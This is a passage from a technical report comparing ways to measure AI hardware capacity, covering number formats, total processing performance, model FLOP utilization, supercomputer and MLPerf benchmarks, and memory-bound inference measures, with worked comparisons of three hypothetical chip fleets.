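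Amazon's Trainium2 supports a pattern that AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* calls 4x sparsity. AWS's launch announcement, *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Instances and Trn2 UltraServers for AI/ML training and inference*, lists 1.3 petaFLOP/s dense and 5.2 sparse. Halving the sparse figure would therefore give twice the chip's dense rating. AWS's technical documentation lists a sparse rating of about 2.6, half the announcement's figure. The dense rating is the same across AWS's pages, which is another reason to use dense ratings throughout.

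TPU figures can differ by another factor of two depending on whether they are per core or per chip. The *TPU Hardware Reference* for Google's JAX programming library lists speeds per core, and a TPU v5p or v7 has two cores.

### Total processing performance

Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, tries to remove the number format from the comparison:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

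For a chip that follows the halving rule, peak throughput at b bits is K ÷ b, where K is constant, so multiplying by b gives K at every precision. The H100's dense TPP is 15,832 at both 8 bits (1,979 × 8) and 16 bits (989.5 × 16). The A100's is 4,992 at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

Correcting for number format is most useful when two machines' ratings are in very different formats. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* reports that Google described a pod of 9,216 TPU v7s, at 42.5 exaFLOP/s, as more than 24 times as powerful as the supercomputer El Capitan, at 1.742 exaFLOP/s. The pod's figure is for 8-bit numbers and El Capitan's is for 64-bit. Multiplying each figure by its bit length gives 340 and 111, which cuts the pod's advantage to about three times. This still overstates the advantage, because the pod's figure is a peak and El Capitan's is a speed it achieved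 on a benchmark.

When a chip breaks the halving rule, it no longer has one TPP:

| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 15,832 | none |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 |
| Trainium3 | 10,736 | 20,136 | 10,068 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

Anyone using TPP has to choose one product for each chip, usually the highest, so the comparison again depends on the number format. Epoch AI measures price-performance in TPP and finds that a GB300 chip has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, Nvidia's flagship of 2016. The slower version of the P100 has a TPP of about 300, and 200 times that is 60,000. This matches the GB300's 4-bit product (15,000 × 4), not its 8-bit product of 40,000. So a GB300 chip appears to count as one and a half GB200 chips in Epoch AI's price-performance series,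 although the two count as equal in its H100-equivalents.

TPP also assumes that an operation's value is proportional to its bit length. By its highest TPP, a B300 is worth 54,000 ÷ 15,832 = 3.4 H100s, between the 2.27 of the 8-bit column and the 6.82 of the 4-bit column. But if a model works as well at 4 bits as at 8, a 4-bit multiplication is as useful as an 8-bit one, yet TPP counts it as half. If the model fails at 4 bits, TPP overvalues the chip by including extra speed that the model can't use. Bit length alone doesn't show which case applies. TPP also doesn't correct for a sparse rating entered by mistake or for differences in memory.

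### Which formats developers use

Most frontier developers publish little about the number formats they use, so the evidence for 2025 and 2026 is largely indirect. Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress both treat 8 bits as the norm. This is consistent with Google Cloud's documentation for the TPU v7, which points users to ready-made training recipes in FP8 and BF16.

For inference, the move to 4 bits is well under way on chips that support it. Nvidia says that its 4-bit format, NVFP4, is nearly as accurate as FP8, often within about 1%, though this is the company's own assessment. SemiAnalysis regularly tests Nvidia's B300 chip and compares accuracy and speed at 4 and 8 bits (*NVIDIA B300*). The need for such tests suggests that the results vary by model.

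Training at 4 bits looks less established, but chip makers are preparing for it. Nvidia's *Blackwell Ultra* page lists a February 2026 article that promotes NVFP4 for training as well as inference, and Rubin's specifications have a separate line for 4-bit training. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports a 4-bit speed of 12,600 trillion operations per second for the TPU 8t, a training chip that Google announced in April 2026. These ratings show what the makers expect customers to want, which is weaker evidence than a published training run.

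Differences in number format also make progress between chip generations harder to measure. The TPU 8t's peak of 12,600 TFLOP/s is 2.7 times the TPU v7's 4,614, but the newer figure is for 4-bit numbers and the older one is for 8-bit. If the TPU 8t runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4, its 8-bit peak is 6,300 TFLOP/s, about 1.4 times the TPU v7's.

The 8-bit column is the best single choice for a total that covers both training and inference. The 16-bit column suits BF16 training runs and official Chinese totals, which are in 16-bit operations. The 4-bit column is better seen as an upper limit for inference on recent chips, because developers often keep some of a model's calculations at higher precision.

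Those calculations hold the chip back more than one might expect. If a share s of the operations runs at 4 bits and the rest at 8, a B300's average peak is:

1 ÷ (s ÷ 13,500 + (1 − s) ÷ 4,500)

With s at one half, this gives 6,750 trillion operations per second, only 1.5 times the 8-bit speed, because the 8-bit half takes three times as long as the 4-bit half. The B300 is then worth 3.4 H100s, the same figure its highest TPP gives, so for this chip TPP happens to give the right weight for a job with half of its operations at 4 bits. With s at 80%, the speed is 2.1 times the 8-bit speed.

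### The three fleets at 16 and 4 bits

Fleet A has 100,000 B300s, fleet B has 240,000 H100s, and fleet C has 300,000 H20s. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, so the calculation assumes that its 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, or 148 trillion operations per second, and that it has no 4-bit arithmetic.

| Fleet | ExaFLOP/s at 16 bits | ExaFLOP/s at 8 bits | ExaFLOP/s at 4 bits | H100e at 16 or 8 bits | H100e at 4 bits |
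|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 225 | 450 | 1,350 | 227,000 | 682,000 |
| B | 237 | 475 | 475 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| C | 44 | 89 | 89 | 45,000 | 45,000 |

Moving from 8 to 16 bits halves every fleet's exaFLOP/s but doesn't change its H100-equivalents. At 4 bits, A is 2.8 times as large as B instead of 6% smaller, and 15 times as large as C instead of 5 times. Measured by highest TPP, A is 42% larger than B.

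Under the formula for mixed work, A's total exceeds B's once more than about 8% of A's operations use 4-bit numbers. A is therefore the larger fleet for inference under almost any plausible assumption about 4-bit use, but B keeps its narrow lead for training done entirely in FP8 or BF16.

Ranking the fleets by integer performance would give yet another order. At INT8, a B300 in an HGX server has a dense peak of only about 190 trillion operations per second, which gives fleet A roughly 19 exa-operations per second. If the H20, like the H100, is as fast at INT8 as at FP8, fleet C has 89 exa-operations per second and fleet A comes last.

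## From peak speed to the speed that is achieved

A chip reaches its peak throughput only when all its arithmetic units are busy on every clock cycle, and no real workload keeps them that busy. The AI company Reflection trained a model called Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in 21.9 days. At the chips' 16-bit peak, the same arithmetic would have taken 2.8 days.

### Model FLOP utilization

Developers usually express this gap as model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of peak throughput that goes into the arithmetic a model strictly requires:

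MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput per chip)

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (or weight) for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts two of these, a multiplication and an addition, for processing the token, and about four for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. The guide adds a separate term for attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to each other, because the computation it requires grows with the length of the text.

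Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its weights, and the calculation uses its 23.4 billion active parameters rather than its total of 501.3 billion. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the other inputs: 23.8 trillion tokens, and a dense 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second per chip. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days, which leaves 20.2 days, or about 1.75 million seconds.

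- Work done: 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Peak of the cluster: 6,144 × 2,250 trillion = 1.38 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- Possible work at peak in 20.2 days: 2.41 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Work done as a share of possible work: about 14%

Reflection reports a higher MFU, 21% in steady running and 18% averaged over every training step. Both figures exclude time when training had stopped and include steps that the company had to repeat after a failure. Only 77% of the time went into steps that contributed to the final model, and multiplying that by the 18% average gives the same 14%.

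The result also depends on which peak is used as the denominator. Beam's training mostly used 16-bit numbers, but H100-equivalents use 8-bit peaks. By that measure, the cluster is about 15,500 H100-equivalents, or 31 exaFLOP/s, and its useful speed of 1.9 exaFLOP/s is only 6% of that peak. About half of the shortfall comes from the number format rather than inefficiency. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does the opposite, dividing the work of 4-bit training runs by the chip's 16-bit peak. A B300 is six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, so a 4-bit run with an MFU of 30% by this method would use about 5% of the chip's 4-bit peak.

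### Where the rest of the peak goes

Some of the loss occurs inside a single chip. SemiAnalysis got 700 to 750 trillion operations per second from H100s, or 70 to 75% of the peak, when it ran only large 16-bit matrix multiplications, the task that suits the chip best (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Memory bandwidth limits many of the other steps. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) profiled the training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend 910C. The chip's matrix unit was over 90% busy during the large multiplications. But attention took about a quarter of the time not spent on communication, and during attention the arithmetic units were mostly idle while the chip moved data.

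Chips that share a large model also lose time exchanging results. In the institute's profile, communication took 52% of the chips' recorded running time. Chips that hold successive layers of a model wait for each other, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts this idle time at about 15 to 25% when a model runs in four stages. On a 512-chip cluster, assigning a job to machines at random can cause network congestion that slows it by a factor of two or three.

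Better software can recover much of this. The institute's engineers changed how they divided the model among the chips, reorganized the communication and rewrote slow routines, which raised MFU from 11.67% to 34.22% on the same type of chip. Replacing one routine that had been delaying communication cut Reflection's time per training step by 10%.

Failures also lower the speed achieved over a whole run. Beam's training had to recover from interruptions 103 times. It typically resumed within ten minutes but took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed, and in 19 cases it crashed again before fully recovering. Reflection held a set of fixes until the last fifth of the run, and these raised the share of time spent on lasting progress from 73% to 92%, a gain of about a quarter with the same hardware.

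### Other kinds of utilization

Hardware FLOP utilization counts every operation the chips perform, while MFU leaves out the recalculation of intermediate results that developers discarded to save memory. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, so a run with an MFU of 30% has a hardware FLOP utilization of 40%.

The "GPU utilization" shown in monitoring software is usually the share of time in which a chip is running any program. As *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out, it can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip waiting for its memory still counts as busy. A company could truthfully report 95% GPU utilization and an MFU of 20% for the same chips.

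None of these figures covers chips that have no job. Reflection ran Beam on 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, which did less urgent work. The 6,144 chips therefore came from racks containing 6,912, and a count of installed chips would include all 6,912. Converting a fleet's peak to its useful training work would require multiplying it by three shares: the share of chips that have a job, the share of time in which the job makes lasting progress, and the MFU. Developers sometimes publish the MFU, but rarely the other two.

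Even two MFU figures may not be comparable. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, estimates a GPU's operations from the model's architecture. For Google's TPUs, it takes the operations that Google's software records and divides them only by the time the chip spent performing them. This excludes idle time, so the TPU figure will tend to be higher than one based on elapsed time. The assumed peak speed can also differ. In *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), the training logs for a Huawei cluster imply a peak of about 353 trillion operations per second per chip, less than half of the 752 to 800 trillion that other sources give for the 910C. The logs probably count each of the 910C's two pieces of silicon as a chip. Even so, the implied peak for the pair is 6 to 12% below the other figures, which raises the reported MFU by about the same amount.

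### MFU on Nvidia, Huawei and Google chips

The table shows figures from recent training runs. The Neurograf figures come from *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of small Romanian language models. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a large mixture-of-experts model trained on Huawei chips.

| Model | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Beam (23.4 billion active parameters) | 6,144 Nvidia GB300s | 18% average, 21% steady |
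| Neurograf, 560 million to 3.2 billion parameters | 4 Nvidia H100s | 48–52% |
| Neurograf, 160 million parameters | 4 Nvidia H100s | 12% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 Huawei Ascends | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), post-training | Huawei Ascend 910Cs in a CloudMatrix384 system | 12% before tuning, 34% after |

The type of work seems to matter at least as much as the maker of the chip. On the same four H100s, MFU varied fourfold with the size of the model. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% when Reflection trained it on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% at 512,000, though part of that drop probably comes from the company's formula, which leaves out attention. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 21% in the main phase of training to 14% with longer texts. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports the lowest figure, 1.43% for a recommendation model on six Nvidia A800s. Such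 models mostly look up stored values and do little arithmetic.

Huawei's chips do not come out behind in this table, which is surprising because Blablová and Rahman describe the company's software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and refer to historically poor utilization in large clusters of its chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that a GB300 has three to five times the raw computing power of a recent Ascend chip but delivers eight to ten times as much training work. In the published runs, however, the GB300's advantage over Huawei's 910C fell from about threefold at peak to less than twofold in useful operations. A GB300 in the Beam run did about 470 trillion useful operations per second at an MFU of 21%, while a 910C did roughly 260 trillion at 34%.

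This isn't strong evidence that Huawei has caught up. The two teams trained different models at different stages, the Huawei figure came after a lot of tuning, and neither figure includes time lost to failures. Cunningham's ratio is a modelled estimate rather than a measurement, so it doesn't settle the question either. Settling it would require training the same model on both chips, with good software for each.

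Google's TPUs appear to have no comparable recent figure from a large training run. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* instead recommends comparing chips by the tokens they process per second on the same model, and warns that the choice of model can favor one maker. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B splits part of its attention calculation into blocks 64 numbers wide. Recent TPUs multiply in grids of 256 by 256, so they fill much of the grid with zeros and do useless work on them.

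Differences of this size can easily change the ranking of fleets with similar peak speeds. Meta reported an MFU of 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model trained on H100s. That is about twice Beam's figure, so the GB300 did only slightly more useful work than the H100 in these two runs, although its 16-bit peak is 2.27 times as high. Llama 3.1 uses all its weights for every token, which gives the chips more arithmetic for each byte they move, so the difference between the models may explain much of the gap in MFU.

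### Measured speed in supercomputing and MLPerf

Supercomputer operators have a standard way to report both kinds of speed. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking, lists each machine's theoretical peak (Rpeak) next to its measured speed (Rmax) on Linpack, a program that solves a very large system of linear equations. The figures below, in petaFLOP/s, come from the June 2026 list (TOP500, 2026).

| System | Rpeak | Rmax | Rmax as a share of Rpeak |
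|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 2,821 | 1,809 | 64% |
| LineShine (China) | 2,736 | 2,198 | 80% |
| Frontier (US) | 2,056 | 1,353 | 66% |
| Aurora (US) | 1,980 | 1,012 | 51% |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1,226 | 1,000 | 82% |

El Capitan's peak speed is 3% higher than LineShine's, but LineShine is 22% faster on Linpack and therefore ranks first in the TOP500. It kept first place in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

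A supercomputer's measured rank depends on the benchmark. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) reports that the two leaders reach only about 1% of their Linpack speeds on HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on moving data. Japan's Fugaku is ninth on Linpack but third on HPCG. LineShine leads both lists but came fourth in June on a benchmark that allows lower-precision arithmetic, which is closer to what AI models use.

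The nearest equivalent for AI is MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* defines the measure as how fast a system can train a model to a target quality. This avoids most arguments about how to count operations, since a system gains nothing by doing useless arithmetic.

Differences in H100-equivalents can be far from differences in training speed. GB200 and GB300 racks count as equal at 8 bits, but at the same scale the GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. Its higher 4-bit rating may explain much of the difference. The newer Rubin has 3.5 times the GB300's 8-bit rating, but Nvidia (2026) reports that it was only 1.4 to 2 times as fast per chip, depending on the benchmark. Software for the Rubin is still new, so its speed advantage will probably grow.

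MLPerf results also show that training speed can grow more slowly than the number of chips. In November 2026, 1,024 GB300s trained a version of DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 8.03 minutes. In the June round, Nvidia had needed 2.02 minutes with 8,192 chips of the same generation, so eight times as many chips were about four times as fast. The comparison is rough because the software changed between rounds.

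But MLPerf covers few of the world's chips. Companies choose what to submit, and only Nvidia had results on all seven benchmarks in November. AMD first submitted results from more than one server in June 2026. Google (2026) published ten results in the November round, from its TPU v7 and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The largest entry that Nvidia reports for that round used 10,240 chips, far fewer than the largest AI companies own. A test that lasts a few minutes also gives little evidence about failures over three weeks.

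No one has a score of either kind for a whole AI fleet. Linpack runs on one machine at one site, while a large company's chips sit in many data centers and belong to several generations. Chips from different makers can't simply work together on one training job, as Cunningham notes, because their software, networks and number formats differ. Testing a fleet would also take it away from paying customers or the company's own research, and the results would help competitors. Outsiders have no access to the machines, so they estimate most fleets from revenue and shipments. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses H100s, is the only system from a large cloud company in the TOP500's top ten. The November list had only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history, which *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links to AI data centers absorbing new hardware.

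### Whether to discount peak figures

Critics argue that peak FLOP/s is an upper limit on a chip's speed, and that adding up these limits hides real differences between chips. SemiAnalysis, which Google Cloud quotes, writes that "what matters is effective FLOPS". The MLPerf results support this view, since a buyer who replaced GB300s with the same number of Rubins would record 3.5 times as many H100-equivalents but train at most twice as fast on those tests.

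The case for peak figures is that anyone can look them up and they stay the same after a chip ships. Utilization can't simply be looked up, and it changes with software. When the Shenzhen institute tuned its software, a total discounted by MFU would have nearly tripled with no new chips. Discounts are also easy to get wrong. Blablová and Rahman cite DeepSeek tests in which the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance. They apply the 60% to the H100's peak, which puts the 910C at about 80% of its own peak. Applying it to the H100's measured speed of 700 to 750 trillion FLOP/s puts the 910C at 56 to 60% of its peak.

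Analysts often have to take the discount from another source. The Chinese company Meituan reported training its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, but didn't report the MFU or the length of the run. Cunningham therefore used the 30% MFU that Huawei had reported for Pangu, and assumed that 40 to 75% of the time went into lasting progress. That range alone changes the estimate of useful work per day by almost a factor of two.

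Whether a discount affects a comparison depends on whether it differs between chips. A uniform discount has the same effect as a change of reference chip: every total shrinks by the same factor, so rankings and market shares stay the same. If chips achieve different shares of their peaks, each type needs its own share, u:

Useful throughput = n₁ × p₁ × u₁ + n₂ × p₂ × u₂ + …

The table shows the effect on the three example fleets, in 16-bit exaFLOP/s. The second column of results uses Beam's steady MFU for the B300s and a figure close to Llama 3.1's for the H100s. The third shows the results if B300 software had matured. The 50% for the H20 is a guess based on its memory being fast relative to its arithmetic.

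| Fleet | Peak | All chips at 35% | B300 21%, H100 40%, H20 50% | B300 40%, H100 35%, H20 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100,000 B300s) | 225 | 79 | 47 | 90 |
| B (240,000 H100s) | 237 | 83 | 95 | 83 |
| C (300,000 H20s) | 44 | 16 | 22 | 22 |

Fleet B's 6% lead over A can grow to about 100% or disappear, depending on which MFU figures are used. A overtakes B if its chips achieve 37% of their peak while B's achieve 35%, and no published data could establish a difference that small. But Fleet C couldn't match B even at 100% of its peak, as long as B's H100s achieve at least 19% of theirs.

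The fleet with higher peak throughput also achieves higher throughput in practice, unless the other fleet's utilization is higher by a larger factor than the lead in peak throughput. Utilization in the large language-model runs above ranges from 18% for Beam to 43% for Llama 3.1, a factor of 2.4. A fivefold lead in peak throughput therefore probably means a lead in achieved training throughput, but a lead of 20% or even 50% between fleets with different chips may not.

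The critics are right about what peak figures leave out, but MFU is a poor correction for a whole fleet because it depends on the model and software version as much as on the chip. The TOP500's solution seems better. It uses peak speed to measure the amount of hardware and lists a measured result beside it, with the workload named. For AI chips, tokens per second on a fixed model would work as the measured result for training. Inference would need separate tests, since memory often limits it more than arithmetic does.

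## Units that weigh memory and communication for inference

A chip running a language model often spends longer fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them. Two chips with the same peak FLOP/s can therefore generate tokens at very different speeds, and several organizations now rate chips for inference by other measures.

### Compute time and data-movement time

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip reads the whole input in parallel and saves intermediate results for every token, called the KV cache. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time. For each new token, it has to read the model's weights again, along with the user's KV cache.

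Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models both stages with one rule:

Time for a stage = the longer of (operations ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The rule uses the longer time instead of the sum because a chip can load one layer's weights while it computes the previous layer. Often one time is also so much longer than the other that adding them would change little.

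Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, running on a GB200 NVL72 rack. The rack's 72 chips have a combined 4-bit peak of 720 petaFLOP/s and a combined memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. The model has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and it uses about 32 billion of them for each token. The rack serves B users at once, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

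Prefill takes 2 × 32 billion × 8,000 = 512 trillion operations per user, or 0.7 milliseconds at peak. Attention brings this to about 1 millisecond. Reading the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds, but the rack does it once for all users. Each user's KV cache is 280 megabytes, so writing it takes almost no time.

In decode, the rack has to read the 500 gigabytes 1,000 times, once per output token, which takes 868 milliseconds. Reading the KV caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user.

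| Stage | Arithmetic (milliseconds) | Data movement (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | B | 0.9 + 0.0005B |
| Decode | 0.5B | 868 + 0.5B |
| Both | 1.5B | 869 + 0.5B |

Prefill is compute-bound and decode is bandwidth-bound, regardless of the number of users. With 100 users, prefill takes 100 milliseconds. Decode takes 918 milliseconds, although its arithmetic would take at most 50. If the rack runs the stages one after the other, doubling its FLOP/s would shorten the total time by 5%, while doubling its bandwidth would shorten it by 45%.

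Operators can recover some of the idle time by starting the next users' prefill while the current users' decode is waiting for memory. The total time is then the longer of the two sums in the bottom row, which are equal at about 870 users. Memory limits the rack until that point, after which arithmetic is the limit and adding users slows everyone down without producing more tokens. Longer inputs shift the balance toward arithmetic, so with 25,000 input tokens the two sums are equal at 130 users.

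The figure of 870 users is approximate. Epoch AI also gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3B, which would put the crossover at about 1,090 users. Real chips also fall short of both peaks. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture, the best fit was 65% of peak compute, 30% of peak bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With those two efficiencies, the crossover rises to at least 4,500 users, so memory limits the rack over a much wider range of user counts than it would at peak performance.

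The 30% also includes the time that chips spend exchanging results, which the model leaves out, so it does not measure memory alone. All 111 runs used Nvidia chips, so the percentages may not apply to TPUs. The correction is still necessary, because without it the model overestimated the speed of the test runs by a factor of five on average, though by less for the runs with the highest throughput. For a full rack, the correction lowers the estimate from over 600,000 output tokens per second to 400,000.

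### The H20, a slow chip with fast memory

Nvidia's H20 has only 15% of the H100's 8-bit throughput but 119% of its memory bandwidth. By the rule above, it should be much slower at prefill and slightly faster at decode.

The table applies the rule to Kimi K2.6 on two eight-chip servers, each with 100 users who send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. The calculation uses peak speeds and leaves out the arithmetic for attention. It uses 8-bit arithmetic because neither chip can calculate in 4 bits.

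| | Eight H100s (seconds) | Eight H20s (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 3.2 | 21.6 |
| Decode | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Total | 22.9 | 38.1 |
| Total with 95% of the input already in the KV cache | 19.9 | 17.6 |

The H100s are faster when every input is new. The H20s become faster once the server has already processed and cached about 83% of the input, because little prefill remains. Using Epoch AI's fitted efficiencies instead of peak speeds changes the times but not which chips are faster in either case.

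It is realistic for 95% of an AI agent's input to come from the cache, because agents work through a task in many steps and resend a growing record of their work at each one. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark of coding agents in which the share is over 95%. Counting an H20 as 0.15 H100s badly underestimates the chip for that kind of work.

An H20 is also worth more in a fleet that has some H100s. In the example without caching, one H100 server could do the prefill for about five H20 servers, which would then do only decode. If we ignore the time needed to move the caches between servers, these six servers would handle about as many requests as six H100 servers, even though their combined peak throughput is 29% as high. A fixed weight per chip can't capture this, because the H20's value depends on which other chips its owner has.

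The table below ranks the three example fleets by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI lists a GB300 rack at 576 terabytes per second, or 8 per chip. The B300s in fleet A's smaller servers are assumed to have the same bandwidth per chip.

| Fleet | H100-equivalents by 8-bit throughput | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (100,000 B300s) | 227,000 | 800,000 | 239,000 |
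| B (240,000 H100s) | 240,000 | 804,000 | 240,000 |
| C (300,000 H20s) | 45,000 | 1,200,000 | 358,000 |

Fleet C goes from a distant last to first by a margin of about 50%, while A and B are practically tied.

### Memory capacity and the links between chips

Bandwidth alone is not a good unit for inference either. A server has to hold the model's weights before it can serve anyone, and only the memory that remains is available for KV caches. Kimi K2.6 again makes a useful example. A conversation of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 gigabytes of cache, which limits the number of such conversations that a system can hold at once:

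| System | Memory (terabytes) | Left after the weights (terabytes) | Conversations per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 0.64 | 0.14 | 4 |
| Eight H200s | 1.13 | 0.63 | 18 |
| Eight B300s | 2.1 | 1.6 | 45 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 20.7 | 20.2 | 63 |

A GB300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but room for 16 times as many conversations, because the model weights take up most of an H100 server's memory and very little of a GB300 rack's. The H200, which IFP calls essentially a memory-heavy H100, has room for more than four times as many conversations as the H100.

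The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. If the weights took up only 20 gigabytes, each chip could hold its own copy, and a GB300 would have room for about 4.5 times as many conversations as an H100.

An operator could spread Kimi K2.6 over nine H100 servers instead of one and free a lot of memory, but the chips would have to exchange results over a slower network. Fast links connect all 72 chips in a GB300 rack, but only eight in one of Nvidia's HGX servers.

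SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares the two racks running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with inputs of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 1,000. The racks have the same memory bandwidth and links, but the GB300 has 1.5 times the memory and 1.5 times the 4-bit speed. At 27 tokens per second for each user, the GB300 produced 6,182 tokens per second per chip and the GB200 produced 2,189. This is a 2.8-fold difference, although the chips count as equal in 8-bit H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis attributes it to the extra memory, which lets the operator divide the model among the chips in a way that would not fit on the GB200 rack.

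### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Li's Inference Performance Index (November 2026) is an attempt to combine all of this into one number per chip. Epoch AI built it because gains in inference can be much larger than gains in FLOP/s (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

*Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes the index as a modeled estimate of how much agentic work a chip can handle on a fixed workload, expressed in GB300-equivalents. Epoch AI distinguishes three quantities that trade off against each other: concurrency (how many requests a chip serves at once), output speed (tokens per second for each request) and throughput (tokens per second for each chip). An operator can raise throughput by serving more requests together, but each user then waits longer. Throughput comparisons between chips are therefore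 fair only if the workloads and output speeds are comparable.

On this index, one GB300 in a 72-chip rack has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100, compared with about 2.5 times when measured by 8-bit throughput. It has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, although the two use the same silicon.

| Chip | H100-equivalents by 8-bit throughput | H100s by the index | GB300-equivalents by the index |
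|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| B300, eight-chip server | 2.27 | about 13 | 0.53 |
| GB300, 72-chip rack | 2.53 | about 25 | 1 |

Fleet A would come to about 53,000 GB300-equivalents and fleet B to 9,600. That makes A 5.5 times as large as B for agentic work, although A has 5% less 8-bit throughput and the same bandwidth. Fleet C could match A only if an H20 were equivalent to 4.4 H100s, which seems unlikely because it has 1.19 times the bandwidth of an H100. So total memory bandwidth and a fuller model of inference can give different answers about which fleet is largest, even though both are meant to correct FLOP/s.

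The ratio of 25 seems plausible given the 16-fold difference in room for long conversations, but it does not hold for all inference. With short chats, a GB300 rack reaches its arithmetic limit long before it fills its memory, so the extra capacity helps less. A small model would also narrow the gap. The index doesn't cover training, where memory and links matter in different proportions.

The index also requires more information about a fleet than FLOP/s does. Giving B300s in smaller servers the rack version's 8-bit rating overstates their throughput by only about 11%, but giving them the rack version's index score would overstate their inference capacity by 90%. An analyst who knows how many chips a company bought, but not what kind of server they came in, can therefore estimate the company's FLOP/s well but its index score only roughly. The same uncertainty about servers affects any growth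 figure based on the index, such as Li's estimate for inference capacity.

### Tests on real hardware

Instead of estimating a chip's inference performance, one can measure it by running an AI model on the chip. The best-known public tests are InferenceX, from SemiAnalysis, which also supplied the runs that Epoch AI used for calibration. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes continuous tests on hundreds of chips, ranging from the H100 to the GB300 rack, with popular open-source software. Each system gets a curve instead of a single score, because throughput per chip depends on how fast each user's answer has to arrive.

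InferenceX originally used fixed-length requests, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, in which coding agents work through many turns, start sub-agents and accumulate up to a million tokens of context. Quilici and colleagues argue that such work now dominates commercial inference.

How a chip compares with others can depend on which test its maker has results for. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) presents the first independent InferenceX results for Google's TPU v7. According to the summary in *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026), the TPU v7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 when running Qwen 3.5 397B in FP8. Its peak 8-bit throughput is only slightly higher than that of those two chips in their eight-chip servers. Converting the per-dollar figure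 into a weight per chip would require the prices. The test also used single-turn requests, whereas many TPU customers were asking for AgentX results.

AgentPerf, a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, uses a more intuitive unit: the number of AI agents a system can serve at once, per chip or per megawatt. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's first results, with agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A GB300 served 57.5 agents and an H200 served 1.4. Per megawatt, the figures were 61,400 for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200.

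The per-chip and per-megawatt figures together imply about 0.94 kilowatts for each GB300 and 0.54 for each H200. The H200 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, so the megawatt in AgentPerf probably refers to the power the system drew during the test, not its rated power. A company with a 100-megawatt site therefore can't multiply the per-megawatt figure by 100 to find how many agents it could serve.

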